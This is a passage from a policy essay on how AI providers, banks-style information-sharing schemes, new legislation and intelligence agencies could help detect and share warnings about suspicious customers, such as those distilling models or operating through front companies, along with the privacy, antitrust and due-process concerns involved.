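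Congress has so far concentrated on incidents. A June 2026 draft bill would require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Developers could have to report a dangerous model failure, but they probably would not have to report a customer with a suspicious owner before that customer had done anything.

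Reports to government would also affect privacy more than a provider's own checks do. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers have no constitutional expectation of privacy in records held by their bank. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for extended records of a mobile phone's location, even though the phone company held them. A court might treat prompts more like the phone records because they can reveal an illness, a legal problem or a political plan, while billing details for rented chips look more like the bank records.

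The method of detection also matters legally. Online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material when they know about it, but federal law does not require them to search for it. If the government compelled AI companies to search prompts and report what they found, courts might treat the companies as government agents and apply constitutional limits on searches. Lawmakers would reduce this risk by requiring reports on identity, ownership and billing but excluding prompts unless investigators obtained a warrant.

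### How banks compare customers

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. To take part, a bank registers with FinCEN and renews its registration every year. If it becomes suspicious of payments from a company that banks elsewhere, it can confirm that the other bank is also registered, then ask who controls the company and whether the payments fit its business. The other bank may decline to answer.

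The first bank can use the answer to decide whether to keep its own customer or file a report. It must keep the information secure and cannot use it for marketing. If both banks follow the rules, customers cannot sue them for sharing the information or for not disclosing that they did. Neither bank may reveal that it has filed a suspicious-activity report.

Model developers and cloud providers cannot normally use this system, because it covers institutions that must have anti-money-laundering programmes. A similar system for them could help identify customers who split work among several companies or move to a competitor after a refusal. It would also help with account fraud, since one group may use the same payment cards and devices at several companies. It would be less useful against a patient organisation that rented from one provider and raised no suspicion.

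Companies that share warnings about customers spread mistakes as well as facts, as has happened for years with Cifas, a British database through which banks and other companies exchange records of suspected fraud. Members add hundreds of thousands of cases a year, and a record can make it hard for a customer to open a bank account for up to six years. Customers can complain to the company and then to Cifas or the financial ombudsman, who can have a mistaken record removed. An exchange among AI companies would need a similar remedy. It would also be safer if members shared the evidence behind a suspicion and each made its own decision, instead of circulating a list of people to refuse.

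### What AI companies share now

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as suspected attackers, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It says the exchanges led to concrete improvements but gives no figures that would let outsiders judge their value.

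OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the forum to detect distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. They limit what they share because they remain unsure what antitrust law allows. Their uncertainty is understandable, because rivals that jointly decide whom to refuse can look like a cartel. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), who runs the forum, asked Congress in June for clearer guidance on antitrust and export law. He considered guidance on distillation especially valuable.

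In a lawsuit filed in September, the plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The case does not concern customer information, and the allegation may fail, but a company lawyer could still cite it as a reason not to tell a rival about a suspicious customer.

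| | Section 314(b) | Frontier Model Forum agreement | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Registered financial institutions | Six member companies | Private companies and government |
| What they share | Suspected money laundering or terrorist financing | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities of frontier AI | Technical signs of cyber threats, and defences |
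| Use in refusing a customer | Expressly allowed | Not among its nine listed uses, though threat detection is | Allowed for cybersecurity purposes |
| Legal protection | Protection from customers' lawsuits | None beyond the contract | Protection from lawsuits and an antitrust exemption |

### The 2015 Act and the October bill

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 could solve part of the antitrust problem. It lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators", such as the network addresses used in an attack, and protects them from legal liability if they follow its rules. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the bill because they feared its vague definitions and legal immunity would encourage companies to give the government too much personal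 data.

The Act clearly covers an espionage campaign like GTG-1002's, in which one developer could warn others about the attackers' infrastructure. It is less certain to cover distillation. The Act defines a threat as an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a computer system or its information, and excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. A network of accounts opened with stolen identities may qualify, but a customer who copies the model's answers under his own name may only have broken a contract. A Singapore company with a hidden Chinese owner that rents chips and attacks nobody fits the definition even less.

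The Act may soon lapse. It lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, according to The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026), and a temporary funding law now keeps it in force only through December 11, 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but MeriTalk reported in November that the Senate had not begun debating its own version. At the start of December, Congress still had no agreement on government funding beyond the 11th, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. If the Act lapses, companies can still share information, but it will not protect new exchanges, and their lawyers may tell them to wait.

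Another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, addresses distillation directly. Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced it on October 22, 2026. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would have to distinguish attacks from the legitimate exchange that has helped open models develop. The definition could be the bill's most useful result because companies would know more precisely what conduct to look for.

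The bill would not produce quick results. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, NIST would have 180 days after enactment to begin consulting companies, no deadline for finishing the standards, and a year after finishing them to publish them. Neither Johnson nor MeriTalk describes any new antitrust protection or any duty to exchange information about customers, so a provider that agreed with the standards could still hesitate to share such information with a competitor.

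Sharing could also favour large companies. A small cloud provider may not belong to the forum and may lack staff to interpret technical warnings. If the largest companies became better at excluding evaders, some evaders would move to smaller providers. An exchange could offer simple alerts at little cost to any provider that accepted its security and privacy rules, though each new member might also leak the information.

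### Warnings from intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies can help with the customers whom providers are least able to identify. An agency might learn from an intercepted message that a military supplier controls an ordinary-looking company in Singapore, a link that no review of the company's documents would reveal. It could give the provider the company's name, or a network address or payment card to look for in its records.

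The US government has begun to offer this kind of help. In April 2026 the White House promised to tell AI companies more about the tactics and actors behind distillation campaigns, as MyJoyOnline's *White House memo claims mass AI theft by Chinese firms* reported. In June, President Trump directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). These are commitments to share information, and do not show how many useful warnings have reached the companies.

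A public accusation gives a provider less useful information. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's Fable model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). A provider that had never knowingly served Moonshot would have learned that the company was a concern, but not which of the provider's accounts it might be using.

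Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act provides a closer precedent. Investigators can ask FinCEN to send thousands of financial institutions the names of people or companies they reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism. The institutions search their records and report any match within two weeks. Investigators then need a subpoena or other legal process to obtain the customer's records. AI and cloud providers could run the same kind of search without giving the government a list of all their customers. The search would find a front company only if investigators already knew its name.

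Secret evidence is hard for an innocent customer to challenge. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had violated a charity's right to due process because it had not given adequate notice of its reasons for imposing sanctions, or tried to reduce the harm of relying on classified evidence, for example by providing an unclassified summary. The court still upheld the sanctions because it thought a fairer procedure would not have changed the result. A customer refused after a private government warning might be worse off than the charity, because it may never learn that the government was involved.

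Agencies also have reasons to be cautious about sharing intelligence with providers. If a provider closes an account the day after a warning, the customer may realise that somebody is watching and change its methods. The agency might also expose the source of the information. Small providers may have no employee with a security clearance, so an agency would have to remove the classified details or exclude those providers.

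After a warning about a customer, a provider could withhold the most dangerous functions while it asked for evidence of ownership, and leave ordinary access in place unless officials or its own investigation produced stronger grounds for ending it. This would give a real front company some time to prepare a reply, but a mistaken warning would not immediately close an honest business's account.
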